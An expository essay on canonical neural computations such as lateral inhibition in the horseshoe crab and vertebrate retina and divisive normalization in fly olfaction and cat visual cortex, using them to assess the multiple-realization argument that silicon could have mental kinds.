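# Canonical neural computations across animal phyla and whether digital hardware can share them

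## What a canonical neural computation is and how the argument to silicon runs

A canonical neural computation is a standard operation that nervous systems apply in many places and to many problems, whatever circuit carries it out. One candidate is lateral inhibition, in which activity in a cell's neighbours suppresses the cell's own response. Another is divisive normalization, which divides a cell's response by a constant plus the pooled activity of many cells. A third is coincidence detection, in which a cell responds most when two signals arrive together. Neuroscientists have reported such operations in animals as distantly related as flies and monkeys, whose brains are built quite differently. This interests philosophers of mind because, if very different tissues perform the same operation, perhaps having a mind depends on the operation and not the tissue, and a computer chip might serve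 as well as a brain.

### Neurons and the operations they perform

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly at junctions called synapses, and sends out its own signal. Excitation pushes the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane towards a threshold, at which the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond. Inhibition pushes the voltage away from the threshold, or makes the membrane leakier so that excitation has less effect. The firing rate, in spikes per second, is the usual measure of how strongly a neuron responds. Some neurons, including the light receptors of the vertebrate eye, fire no spikes and signal by the size of the voltage change.

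To describe what a neuron computes is to write its response as a function of its inputs. The simplest well-established case is linear filtering, a weighted sum:

R = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + w₃I₃ + …

Here each I is the activity of one input and each w is the weight the neuron gives it, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Suppose a cell weights the middle of three inputs by 1 and the two on either side by −½. Inputs of 10, 10 and 10 produce a response of zero, while inputs of 4, 10 and 4 produce a response of 6. The cell therefore responds to a bright spot but not to even illumination. Vision, hearing and touch all use weighted sums of this kind, at least approximately.

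Exponentiation is the other textbook example. A neuron, or a network of neurons, raises its summed drive to a power, which acts as a soft threshold by suppressing weak drives relative to strong ones. With an exponent of 2, drives of 2 and 6 become 4 and 36, so a threefold difference becomes a ninefold one. In the primary visual cortex of mammals, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, measured exponents mostly lie between 1 and 3.5 and average about 2. The mechanism that triggers eye and limb movements seems to use a similar operation. Longer lists of canonical computations also include coincidence detection, rules for associative learning, and the amplification of a signal by connections that loop back within a circuit.

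The idea behind the term comes from engineering, where designers reuse working modules. Brains may do this in two ways. They may repeat a circuit, and anatomists have proposed a "canonical microcircuit", a pattern of wiring that recurs across the cerebral cortex. They may also repeat a computation, which different brain regions and species may carry out with different wiring and components. For divisive normalization, *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* lists four leading proposed mechanisms: inhibition that makes the membrane leakier, synapses that weaken with use, inhibition that acts on the incoming fibres before they reach the cell, and circuits that amplify weak inputs more than strong ones.

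Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, use "canonical" for computations that recur across areas of the primate cortex. An operation could be canonical in this narrower sense without occurring in any insect. The argument about silicon depends on the broader claim that the operation recurs across distant branches of the animal kingdom.

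### Marr's three levels

We can say that different tissues perform the same computation only if we can distinguish a computation from the tissue that performs it. The usual way to do this comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. He illustrated the levels with a cash register.

The top level, which Marr called the computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds. It adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two separate piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The second level covers how the device does it, through a representation of the numbers and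 an algorithm that works on them. A register might use Arabic numerals, start from the rightmost digits and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The third level is the hardware. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm that runs in the register's transistors. Marr also gave the example of a machine that plays tic-tac-toe without ever losing, which W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set.

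Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, but not independent. A brain has roughly ten thousand connections per nerve cell, whereas the digital computers he knew had about as many connections as gates. Brains are therefore better suited to parallel algorithms, and conventional computers to serial ones.

Marr and Poggio's earlier version of the scheme, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels. The extra level, between algorithm and hardware, specifies the particular mechanisms that implement an algorithm. It is useful for comparing animals because two nervous systems may differ in how they arrange a computation (by passing signals forward, say, or by feeding the output back) as well as in the cells and molecules that carry it out.

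Canonical computations don't fit neatly into one level of Marr's scheme. Pal and colleagues call normalization a computational-level description that various mechanisms can implement. But Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why. An equation relating inputs to responses describes what a circuit computes. Why the circuit should compute that needs a separate argument, and the answer may differ between an eye and a nose. Marr also listed inhibitory interactions, along with synapses and spikes, under hardware. "Lateral inhibition" can therefore mean either a mechanism, in which cells inhibit their neighbours through particular synapses, or an operation, in which a cell's output falls as its neighbours' activity rises. A chip without synapses could perform lateral inhibition only in the second sense.

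### How far apart the animals are

The three animal phyla that matter most here are chordates (including vertebrates), arthropods (including insects, spiders and crabs) and molluscs (including snails, clams, squid and octopuses). All are bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side. Biologists divide most bilaterians into deuterostomes, which include vertebrates, and protostomes, which include arthropods and molluscs. A fly is thus more closely related to an octopus than to a mouse, though the arthropod and mollusc lineages probably separated soon after protostomes split from deuterostomes.

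Dates for these splits come largely from molecular clocks, which infer the age of a common ancestor from the genetic differences among its descendants and use fossils to set the scale. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* puts the last common ancestor of living bilaterians at about 582 to 569 million years ago and that of living protostomes at about 571 to 559 million. Other studies consider both younger and older dates. Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, also tested a timescale, drawn from work by Budd and Mann, on which the bilaterian ancestor lived 545 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, reject a Chinese fossil deposit as an upper limit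 on the age of the group. Using older deposits instead, they get central estimates of 667 to 692 million years.

The estimates span nearly 150 million years, but this hardly affects the argument about silicon. All of them place the split between the line leading to vertebrates and the line leading to arthropods and molluscs more than 500 million years ago, which left ample time for nervous systems to diverge. No date for the split can establish whether the common ancestor already had a given operation.

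### Realization, multiple realization and mental kinds

In philosophy, realization is the relation between a function, or some other higher-level property, and the physical mechanism that carries it out. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro explain it with watches in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017). Gears and a spring realize the function of keeping time in one watch, and a digital circuit realizes it in another. Multiple realization occurs when relevantly different mechanisms realize the same kind of thing. The word "relevantly" excludes trivial cases, such as two analogue watches that differ only in the length of the minute hand. How to draw that line for brains is disputed.

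A mental kind is a category of mental state or capacity, such as pain or memory, that supports generalizations across its members. If memory is a mental kind, what we learn about memory in general should also hold for new cases. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, suggests thinking of kinds as whatever the best explanations of cognition mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* states the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind. Polger offers memory as a possible example. Humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using their mushroom bodies, which are quite different structures, and an implanted silicon chip might someday do the same job.

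The thesis became prominent as an objection to the view, held by some philosophers in the 1950s, that sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H₂O, with one physical kind for each mental kind. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, and that it would be surprising if they were all in the same kind of brain state when they were. Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers of cells, for example, while a reptile's simpler cortex has three. To identify pain with a brain state, a philosopher would need to find a physical and chemical state that the brains of a mammal, a reptile and an octopus could all be in but that no creature incapable of pain could be in, and Putnam thought it ambitious to suppose that such a state exists.

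An analogy with computers made the objection persuasive. As Polger notes, no single physical process takes place in every machine that executes a "copy" command. He also defines multiple realizability to include both actual and merely possible realizers. Comparative neuroscience can show that several tissues actually realize a function, but a claim about silicon minds is about possible realizers.

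Canonical computations can be compared across species more precisely than pain, which was Putnam's example in this debate. Nobody has an instrument for establishing that an octopus's pain is the same state as a mouse's, but a physiologist can measure whether cells in two animals follow the same equation. However, an equation for firing rates is sub-personal, meaning that it describes how parts of a brain work and not the subject who thinks and feels.

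### The argument in six steps

Put together, these pieces yield an argument from animal brains to silicon.

1. The same operation occurs in distant animal phyla.
2. The tissue that performs it differs between those phyla in relevant ways.
3. So the operation belongs to a level above the tissue.
4. Silicon can perform the operation.
5. Mental kinds lie at that same level.
6. So silicon can have mental kinds.

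Steps 3 and 6 are inferences, and the other four are premises. The conclusion is about what is possible, so it could be true even if no existing chip has any mental states.

Evidence for step 1 comes mainly from electrical and optical recordings. An experimenter presents stimuli of different strengths, alone and in combination, records a cell's responses, and checks whether one equation fits the results in both animals when its constants are free to vary. The test is stricter when rival equations are fitted to the same data too. Behaviour can also provide evidence when the equation predicts how an animal will respond to a mixture of two stimuli.

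A good curve fit reveals little about the underlying mechanism, so the claim about different tissue (step 2) needs other experiments. Anatomists trace which cells connect to which. Physiologists block a chemical messenger or silence a type of cell and see whether the operation persists. Evidence from genes, cell types and embryonic development also helps to distinguish homology, which is likeness inherited from a common ancestor, from convergence, which is likeness that evolved independently. Lineages that evolved an operation independently are more likely to use different parts for it, although they may rely on the same inherited genes.

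Step 3, the claim that the operation belongs to a higher level, depends on whether grouping a fly's cells with a monkey's under one equation lets scientists predict or explain anything they would miss by studying each tissue separately. No recording could establish the claim by itself. Philosophers also disagree about how alike two cases must be to form one kind, and how different their mechanisms must be to count as distinct.

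The evidence for step 4 comes from engineering. *Neural pathways and computations that achieve stable contrast processing*, a study of fly vision, notes that normalization also appears in convolutional neural networks, programs for recognizing images, where it improves performance on new examples. These programs calculate the ratio on a general-purpose processor, but a circuit could also divide physically, with one current reducing the effect of another. Someone who requires more than correct outputs might accept that the circuit performs the same computation as the brain but deny that the program does.

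Step 5 requires both neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. One connection between them comes from perceptual experiments, in which a patch of texture looks lower in contrast when a high-contrast texture surrounds it. The normalization model can explain this illusion if perceived contrast follows the average activity of the cells that respond to the patch. Interventions would give stronger evidence. If altering the operation altered a mental capacity, and replacing the tissue while preserving the operation left that capacity intact, the capacity would seem to depend on the operation rather than on the tissue. Experimenters can try to alter the operation in living animals, but replacing the tissue is much harder. For pain or conscious experience, replacement raises a further difficulty, because an animal or a machine might behave just as before even if the experience were gone.

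## Lateral inhibition in the horseshoe crab and the vertebrate retina

Physiologists first measured lateral inhibition in detail in the eye of the horseshoe crab, *Limulus polyphemus*, an arthropod. Each of its two large side eyes has about a thousand facets. Each facet covers an ommatidium, a cluster of light-sensitive cells around the tip of a single neuron called the eccentric cell. This neuron's axon (the long fibre that carries its spikes) joins the optic nerve. The adult nerve frays easily, and in 1931 Keffer Hartline and Clarence Graham split one until a single active fibre remained, which let them record from one ommatidium at a time.

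Hartline (1967), in his Nobel lecture *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, recalled that he first assumed the ommatidia worked independently. Then he noticed that stray light in the laboratory often slowed a fibre's firing, even though more light should have sped it up. The stray light was falling more directly on neighbouring ommatidia, which were inhibiting the one he was recording from. He, Henry Wagner and Floyd Ratliff then kept a steady light on one ommatidium and lit 20 to 30 others around it. The first one's firing slowed substantially and recovered promptly when the surrounding light went off. The slowing was greater when the surrounding light was brighter or covered more ommatidia, and close neighbours generally had more effect than distant ones.

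The inhibition travels through the lateral plexus, a network of fine sideways branches from the axons just behind the ommatidia. Cutting these branches abolishes the inhibition. Electric shocks to the neighbours' fibres produce it even when no light falls on the neighbours, so the spikes in those fibres must cause it.

### An equation for mutual inhibition

Hartline and Ratliff next recorded from two ommatidia at once. In one run of 1.5 seconds, the first fired 53 times when lit alone and 43 times when both were lit. The second dropped from 46 to 35. After repeating this with many combinations of brightness, they found that each unit's loss depended on how fast the other was actually firing at the time, not on how fast the other would have fired alone. Two equations describe the pair:

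r₁ = e₁ − K₁₂(r₂ − t₁₂)

r₂ = e₂ − K₂₁(r₁ − t₂₁)

Each r is a unit's response in spikes per second, and each e is its excitation, defined as the rate at which it fires when lit alone. K₁₂ is the strength with which unit 2 inhibits unit 1. The threshold t₁₂ is the rate that unit 2 must exceed before it inhibits unit 1 at all; below that rate the whole term counts as zero. In a larger group, each unit loses one such term for every neighbour j that acts on it:

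rₚ = eₚ − Σⱼ Kₚⱼ(rⱼ − tₚⱼ)

Suppose two identical units would each fire 50 times a second alone, with K at 0.2 and t at 5. Each unit's loss depends on the other's actual firing rate, so both settle at 42.5, where each loses 0.2 × (42.5 − 5) = 7.5. If the loss depended on the other's excitation instead, each would lose 0.2 × (50 − 5) = 9 and fire at 41. The inhibition is recurrent, because a unit's output affects the inhibition it receives. Their measurements seemed inconsistent until Hartline's group realised this.

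An effect called disinhibition supports the recurrent form. When one ommatidium is being inhibited by a second, lighting a third that is too far from the first to inhibit it directly can make the first fire faster, because the third inhibits the second, which then inhibits the first less. If each ommatidium's response were reduced only in proportion to its neighbours' excitation, lighting the third would not affect the first.

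Experimenters had to find the equation's constants by measurement. Ratliff and Hartline (1959), in *The responses of Limulus optic nerve fibers to patterns of illumination on the receptor mosaic*, measured how they change with distance. They lit a group of six or seven ommatidia and used the firing rate of one as a measure of the group's activity. The group began to inhibit a nearby unit when that rate passed 5.1 spikes per second, and each additional spike per second lowered the unit's rate by 0.17. For a more distant unit, the threshold was 18 and the reduction was 0.07. At a rate of 30, the group would lower the near unit's rate by about 4.2 spikes per second and the far unit's by about 0.8. Occasionally, though, a nearer unit was inhibited less than a farther one, and two units often inhibited each other with unequal strength.

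### How inhibition exaggerates an edge

A feedforward version, in which cells lose a share of their neighbours' inputs and not of their outputs, makes the effect on an edge easy to calculate. Take a row of six cells with inputs 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, and let each cell lose 0.1 of each immediate neighbour's input. Leaving out the two end cells, which have only one neighbour, the outputs are:

- second cell: 10 − 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 8
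- third cell: 10 − 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 7
- fourth cell: 20 − 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 17
- fifth cell: 20 − 0.1 × (20 + 20) = 16

The third cell has a bright neighbour, so it loses more than the second, and the fourth has a dim neighbour, so it loses less than the fifth. The edge stands out because the jump across it is still 10, while the difference between the second and fifth cells has shrunk to 8. With recurrent inhibition of the same strength, no thresholds and a long row of cells on each side, the four outputs would be about 8.4, 7.4, 17.6 and 16.6, so the dip and the peak would still appear.

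Ratliff and Hartline recorded from a single ommatidium in the horseshoe crab's eye and moved the image of an edge across the eye in small steps, because recording from hundreds of fibres at once was impractical. When a mask confined the light to that ommatidium, its firing followed the brightness of the image. Without the mask, its firing dipped on the dim side of the edge and peaked on the bright side. They repeated the experiment with a gradual ramp between a dim and a bright region, and the firing again showed a dip and a peak, although the light had neither.

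Ratliff and Hartline calculated how a row of mutually inhibiting cells would respond to an edge. The result differed little from that of G. A. Fry's 1948 model of human vision, which did not assume mutual inhibition. Finding the same exaggerated edge in two animals would therefore be poor evidence that both use the same algorithm, in Marr's sense. Disinhibition is more informative, but Ratliff and Hartline noted that nobody knew whether it occurs in human vision.

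### The vertebrate version

In the vertebrate retina, a separate type of neuron, the horizontal cell, provides the first stage of lateral inhibition. Horizontal cells lie in a distinct layer, whereas the crab's plexus looks like a random tangle. They connect to many rods and cones, the eye's light receptors. They are also joined to one another by gap junctions, channels that carry current directly between cells, so they can act as a single sheet.

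In the vertebrate retina, light makes a cone release less of its chemical messenger, glutamate. *Lateral Inhibition in the Vertebrate Retina* (Kramer and Davenport, 2015) describes how horizontal cells respond. When light falls on the cones around a central cone, those cones release less glutamate, and the voltage inside the horizontal cell becomes more negative. This makes the central cone's calcium channels open more readily, and the extra calcium makes that cone release more glutamate. Light on the surrounding cones therefore counteracts the effect of light on the central cone. Horizontal cells, like cones, fire no spikes.

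Researchers still disagree about how horizontal cells send their signal back to cones. An early proposal was that they use GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. But drugs that block every known type of GABA receptor leave the feedback intact, and mammals lack the transporter that the horizontal cells of fish, amphibians and reptiles use to release most of their GABA. Another proposal is that current flowing through the horizontal cell changes the voltage in the narrow gap beside the cone. Kramer and Davenport considered the evidence strongest for a third proposal, that the signal is a change in acidity. In zebrafish, a fluorescent sensor attached to the cone's calcium channels detected acidity changes of the right size and timing when light fell on the area around the cone.

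Later work has brought GABA back in a different role. In *Novel hybrid action of GABA mediates inhibitory feedback in the mammalian retina*, the feedback still reaches the cone as a change in acidity, but GABA acts on receptors on the horizontal cells, not the cones. *Horizontal Cell Feedback to Cone Photoreceptors in Mammalian Retina* (Barnes, Grove and colleagues, 2020) develops this as the "GABA-pH hybrid model". *Retinal Neurochemistry*, a more recent review, still treats the molecular basis of the feedback as unresolved.

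Hartline and Ratliff wrote their equation for spike rates and spike thresholds in the crab, so it can't apply unchanged to cells that fire no spikes. The evidence so far supports a looser similarity between the two eyes, in which activity around a cell opposes the cell's own response to light. That is enough for step 1 of the argument about silicon if "the same operation" means lateral inhibition in general, but not if it means one equation that fits both animals.

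### One function or few designs

In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf (2011) presents the crab and the mammal as an actual case of multiple realization. He argues that both eyes perform lateral inhibition, but through mechanisms that neuroscientists would class as different by their ordinary standards. The cell types, wiring and electrical signals differ, and so do the interventions that would disrupt them. One could not expect the crab's plexus to work in a vertebrate retina. Weiskopf finds similar variety within humans, whose sense of touch relies on inhibitory neurons quite unlike those of the retina.

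Two of his contrasts are open to question. He lists histamine as the crab's transmitter and GABA as the mammal's, but GABA's role in mammals remains uncertain. He also says that eccentric cells inhibit themselves and horizontal cells don't. Purple and Dodge (1965), in *Interaction of excitation and inhibition in the eccentric cell in the eye of Limulus*, did trace part of the inhibition in an eccentric cell to its own spikes. But according to *Retinal Neurochemistry*, GABA from a horizontal cell can also act back on the cell that released it. The case for different mechanisms doesn't depend on either contrast, because in the crab branches of the output fibres carry the inhibition and slow the firing of spikes, while in vertebrates a separate layer of cells adjusts how much transmitter a cone releases.

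In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), Lawrence Shapiro drew a different lesson, which Weiskopf reports and responds to. If such distantly related animals both use lateral inhibition, there may be only one or a few ways to build a living system that can process images. This is part of Shapiro's broader argument that physical constraints limit the forms a mind can take. It seems to count against multiple realization, which would lead us to expect many different mechanisms for each capacity.

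I don't think the two readings, as they stand, conflict.

Shapiro's argument is about how many designs work, while Weiskopf's is about how many mechanisms can carry out one design. Perhaps every eye that picks out fine detail needs lateral inhibition, but there are dozens of ways to wire it. Weiskopf accepts that constraints exist but argues that they are mainly functional, meaning that they determine what the parts must do without settling what the parts are.

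A real conflict arises if the constraints extend to the mechanism. Someone on Shapiro's side could say that both eyes use neurons with short sideways connections that oppose their neighbours' responses, and that the remaining differences matter no more than the length of a watch's minute hand. Weiskopf concedes that the retinas may differ less than a mechanical watch does from a digital one, but he compares them to mechanical watches with different gears and springs in different arrangements, and thinks that is different enough. The disagreement is about which differences are relevant, so more recordings from either eye would not settle it.

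Recurrence is also weak evidence that few designs can work. Nobody knows which alternatives arose and were lost during evolution, and two lineages are a small sample. Lateral inhibition needs little more than inhibitory connections between neighbours, so it may recur because it is simple and useful, even if other designs would have worked. Even if few designs worked for living eyes, that would not rule out other materials. Weiskopf points to silicon retinas, chips in which neighbouring units inhibit one another, as further examples of the same function.

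### Mach bands and what a crab perceives

Weiskopf's case also relies on Mach bands, an illusion named after Ernst Mach, who studied it in 1865 at the blurred edges of shadows. People see a dark stripe at the dim end of a gradual ramp from dim to bright, and a light stripe at the bright end. The standard explanation is that lateral inhibition produces a dip and a peak in neural activity, and that perceived brightness follows the activity. In the crab, Ratliff and Hartline's ramp produced a dip and a peak just where people see the stripes.

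Weiskopf warns that the explanation may be wrong. He cites the vision scientist Stephen Palmer's point that retinal inhibition may act over shorter distances than some contrast illusions do. He also cites Luiz Pessoa's objection that people do not seem to see Mach bands at sharp edges, where simple inhibition models predict them. The crab results make this objection more pressing, because the crab's optic nerve showed a dip and a peak at the sharp edge as well as on the ramp. If people see bands only on the ramp, a dip and a peak in the optic nerve can't be enough to make a person see a band.

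Weiskopf replies that his main point would hold whatever causes the bands, because lateral inhibition would still be one function with several mechanisms. This is a fair defence of multiple realization at the level of circuits. But he also says that horseshoe crabs, like primates and cats, perceive Mach bands, and the recordings don't establish this for horseshoe crabs. Ratliff and Hartline worked on eyes that they had cut from the animal with a centimetre or two of optic nerve attached, so their results show only what signal an eye can send to a brain.

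Researchers can compare a predicted pattern of neural activity with what a human observer reports seeing, but a crab can't report what it sees. Inferring a crab's perception from its optic nerve activity assumes the link between activity and experience that Palmer and Pessoa question in humans.

Behaviour could provide some independent evidence. Liu and Passaglia (2009), in *Using the Horseshoe Crab, Limulus Polyphemus, in Vision Research*, describe the animal's visual behaviour as well defined. In his first work on the species, Hartline tethered young horseshoe crabs by the tail between two lights and found that the angle at which they tried to swim away depended on the ratio of the two intensities, not on their absolute strength. This shows that the crabs are sensitive to relative brightness, but it does not test whether they respond to illusory stripes. A closer test would be to train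 or induce a crab to respond to a real faint stripe, then show it a ramp with no stripe and see whether it responded in the same place. If it did, that would show that the exaggerated signal reaches the brain and guides action, but not whether the crab also experiences a stripe.

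## Divisive normalization in fly smell and mammalian vision

Hartline and Ratliff's equation for the horseshoe crab subtracts inhibition from a cell's response. Divisive normalization instead divides the response by the activity of other cells. Physiologists have fitted the same normalization equation to neurons in the fruit fly's smell system and the cat's visual cortex, so these two systems can be compared more exactly than the crab's eye and the vertebrate retina.

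### The normalization equation

A common form of the equation is:

R = γIⁿ / (σⁿ + Iⁿ + Mⁿ)

R is the cell's response, usually in spikes per second. I is the activity of the inputs that drive the cell, and M is the pooled activity of other inputs, which don't drive it. The constant γ (gamma) is the highest response the cell can reach. The constant σ (sigma) sets how sensitive the cell is. When M is zero, an input equal to σ produces half the maximum response. σ also keeps the denominator above zero when there is no input. The exponent n makes the response rise more steeply. Because I appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the response levels off as the input grows, even when M is zero.

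Suppose γ is 100, σ is 10 and n is 2. An input of 20 on its own gives:

100 × 400 / (100 + 400) = 80

Adding a pool of 20 lowers the response:

100 × 400 / (100 + 400 + 400) ≈ 44

If the input and the pool both double to 40, the response hardly changes:

100 × 1,600 / (100 + 1,600 + 1,600) ≈ 48

Further doubling would never raise the response above 50. The response therefore depends mostly on the size of the cell's own input relative to the pool, and very little on the overall strength of the stimulus. This holds only when the inputs are well above σ. If both inputs fall to 10, the response drops to 33.

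Neuroscientists adapt the normalization equation to different systems by weighting the members of the pool or using several exponents. The version with all these options has so many constants that a good fit is weaker evidence for normalization.

### Odours and masks in the fruit fly

A fruit fly's olfactory receptor neurons each carry one type of odour receptor. All the neurons with the same receptor type send their axons to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of synapses in the brain's antennal lobe. There they excite projection neurons, which carry the signal further into the brain. Each projection neuron gets its direct input from a single glomerulus, but other neurons connect the glomeruli to one another, and their overall effect is inhibitory.

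This layout allows an experimenter to vary I and M separately. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, did so with two kinds of odour. A "private" odour excites only one type of receptor neuron. They used 2-butanone for the glomerulus VM7 and trans-2-hexenal for the glomerulus DL5. The "public" odour, pentyl acetate, excites many types of receptor neuron but not the ones that feed VM7 or DL5. The private odour therefore controls a projection neuron's direct input, while the public odour acts as a mask that changes only the input to other glomeruli.

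The experimenters first used only private odours and recorded from the receptor neurons and projection neurons of four glomeruli. Weak inputs produced disproportionately large responses, and strong inputs made the response level off. The equation without M fitted all four glomeruli, with an exponent of 1.5. Three of the response curves were nearly the same, but the fourth was shallower until the experimenters blocked the receptors for GABA, an inhibitory messenger in flies too.

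Next they mixed 2-butanone with pentyl acetate at various concentrations, making 20 stimuli in all. The more pentyl acetate there was, the less the VM7 projection neurons responded to 2-butanone. That alone doesn't establish division by a pool, because inhibition could reduce a response in several ways. In input gain control, the pool adds to the denominator, as in the equation above, and the cell needs more input to reach the same response. In response gain control, the pool scales down the whole curve, including its maximum. With the constants from the worked example and a pool of 20, the two give different results:

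| Input I | Response with no pool | With input gain control | With response gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 11 |
| 20 | 80 | 44 | 44 |
| 100 | 99 | 95 | 55 |

The last column shows response gain control, which multiplies each response by 0.56, a factor chosen to make the two kinds of gain control agree at an input of 20. Input gain control nearly silences the response to a weak input and barely affects the response to a strong one. The flies' neurons behaved this way, and input gain control fitted the recordings from both glomeruli better than response gain control or two models of subtractive inhibition.

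At this stage M was still a free parameter, fitted separately for each concentration of the mask. Olsen and colleagues then measured the voltage across the antenna, which rises in proportion to the total firing of the receptor neurons, and found that the fitted values of M rose in proportion to it too. The model now depended on two measured variables, the firing of a projection neuron's own receptor neurons and the total activity of all receptor neurons. With its constants fixed from the earlier experiments, the model predicted how the projection neurons would respond to odours not used to build it. The predictions accounted for 95% of the variance in VM7 and 87% in DL5. This is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit, because no parameters were adjusted to match the new responses.

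The wiring is harder to infer. Olsen and colleagues assumed that every glomerulus inhibits every other equally, but sparser connections also fitted the data well. This is because different types of receptor neuron tend to respond together, so a sample of them approximates the total. The anatomy supports denser connections, since most neurons that connect glomeruli reach the majority of them. The pool's effect is also not uniform, as it suppressed VM7 more than DL5.

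To find out what causes the suppression, the experimenters used two drugs together to block both main classes of GABA receptor, GABA-A and GABA-B. In VM7, the response to the mixture recovered to a level not significantly different from the response to the private odour alone. Most of the suppression therefore clearly depends on GABA, although with only five recordings, a small remaining effect could have escaped notice.

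The inhibition acts mainly on the ends of the receptor neurons' axons, before the signal crosses to the projection neuron. This helps to explain why the fly has input gain control. The response levels off because the synapses weaken with use and because a neuron needs a moment to recover after each spike. Both limits apply after the inhibition has reduced the signal, so it takes a stronger input to reach the maximum response, but the maximum stays the same.

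Olsen and colleagues also simulated what normalization might do for the fly, using published responses of 24 types of receptor neuron to 176 stimuli. Strong odours excite most types and weak ones excite few, so a single dimension, roughly the overall intensity, accounted for 49% of the variation between stimuli. After simulated normalization, the leading dimension accounted for 25%. Simple classifiers, each trained to pick out one odour from a weighted sum of the activity, also made fewer mistakes, because strong odours no longer set off nearly all the classifiers. Classifiers trained to recognise an odour at three different concentrations improved as well. We can't tell from the simulation whether the fly itself smells better as a result. Flies can also tell concentrations apart, so complete normalization would discard information they use, but in the simulation the strongest odours still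 produced larger responses than the weakest.

### Contrast in the visual cortex

The model that Olsen and colleagues tested in flies came from research on cats. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, called simple cells, respond best to a bar at one orientation. The textbook account treated them as linear filters whose negative outputs are cut off, because a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that the cells also inhibit one another, which normalizes their responses for contrast, the difference in brightness between the light and dark parts of an image.

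Heeger (1993) set out the steps in *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators*. Each model cell takes a weighted sum of the light intensities over a small region and the recent past, then sets a negative sum to zero or squares a positive one. It divides the result by a constant plus the summed activity of many cells, including itself, that prefer different patterns.

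The model explains saturation, in which a cortical cell's response rises and then levels off as the contrast of a grating (a pattern of stripes) increases. The grating's contrast drives the pool whatever its orientation, so the model predicts that the response should level off at the same contrasts for every orientation. When the grating is tilted away from the cell's preferred orientation, the response is much weaker but does level off at the same contrasts, far below any limit on the firing rate. Suppose σ is a contrast of 10% and n is 2, and that a cell's maximum response is 100 for its preferred orientation and 20 for a tilted one. At contrasts of 10%, 20% and 40%, the preferred grating gives 50, 80 and 94, and the tilted one gives 10, 16 and 19. The ratio stays at five to one, so the cell's orientation preference survives changes in contrast. If saturation came from a limit on the firing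 rate, the two responses would move closer together at high contrast.

The other main result is cross-orientation suppression. A grating at right angles to the preferred one produces little or no response when shown alone. When an experimenter lays it over a preferred grating, however, it reduces the response to that grating. If cₜ is the contrast of the preferred (test) grating and cₘ the contrast of the mask, the model gives:

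R = γcₜⁿ / (σⁿ + cₜⁿ + cₘⁿ)

This is the fly equation with contrasts in place of receptor neuron firing. The mask grating corresponds to the public odour.

The model also makes a less obvious prediction about masks that do excite the cell a little. With an exponent of 1, the response to two gratings is:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂) / (σ + c₁ + c₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ measure how well each grating drives the cell. If they are 100 and 20, σ is 10, and both contrasts are 40, the response is 80 to the first grating alone, 16 to the second alone, and about 53 to the two together. So a grating that excites the cell by itself should reduce the cell's response when shown with a more effective one. Recordings from visual cortex show this reversal. A fixed subtraction has trouble explaining it, because the same grating would have to raise the response in one case and lower it in the other.

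Simple cells also depart from linear filtering in other ways that suggest gain control. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1999) report that simple cells' responses to two superimposed gratings averaged only two thirds of what their responses to the separate gratings predicted. Heeger also applied the model to a discrepancy in responses to motion. A flickering grating is the sum of two gratings that drift in opposite directions, each with half its contrast, so a linear cell's responses to flickering gratings should predict its responses to drifting ones. For gratings drifting in a cell's non-preferred direction, this prediction is too high. In the model, the pool sums squared contrast. A drifting grating of contrast c contributes c², while a flickering one contributes (c/2)² + (c/2)², or half as much. The drifting grating therefore causes more suppression, and the cell responds less than the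 linear prediction.

The equation accounts for much of what these cells do, but the cortical evidence is weaker than the fly evidence in one respect. Olsen and colleagues measured the activity of the pool in the fly, whereas the cortical equation uses stimulus contrast in place of that activity. An experimenter can show that something proportional to contrast divides the response without knowing which cells are responsible.

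### What suppresses a cortical cell

In Heeger's 1992 model, inhibition between cortical cells produces normalization. Freeman, Durand and colleagues tested that idea in cats in *Suppression without Inhibition in Visual Cortex* (2002) and found evidence against it, at least for cross-orientation suppression.

Their first test used masks that drifted too fast for the cortex to follow. Visual signals reach the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus. LGN neurons often respond strongly to gratings that drift at more than 20 cycles per second, but the average cortical neuron's response fell to half its maximum at 7.5 cycles per second. If cortical neurons caused the suppression, fast masks should have caused little of it. Instead, suppression didn't fall to half until the mask reached an average of 19.4 cycles per second. That average is an underestimate,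 because in 26 of the 44 cells even the fastest mask available didn't halve the suppression.

The second test relied on adaptation. After an animal looks at a grating for a long time, the cortical neurons that prefer it respond much less, while LGN neurons are largely unaffected. If cortical neurons cause the suppression, prolonged viewing of the mask should therefore weaken it. Freeman and colleagues found no consistent change in suppression, which rose mildly in 16 of 30 cells and fell mildly in 13.

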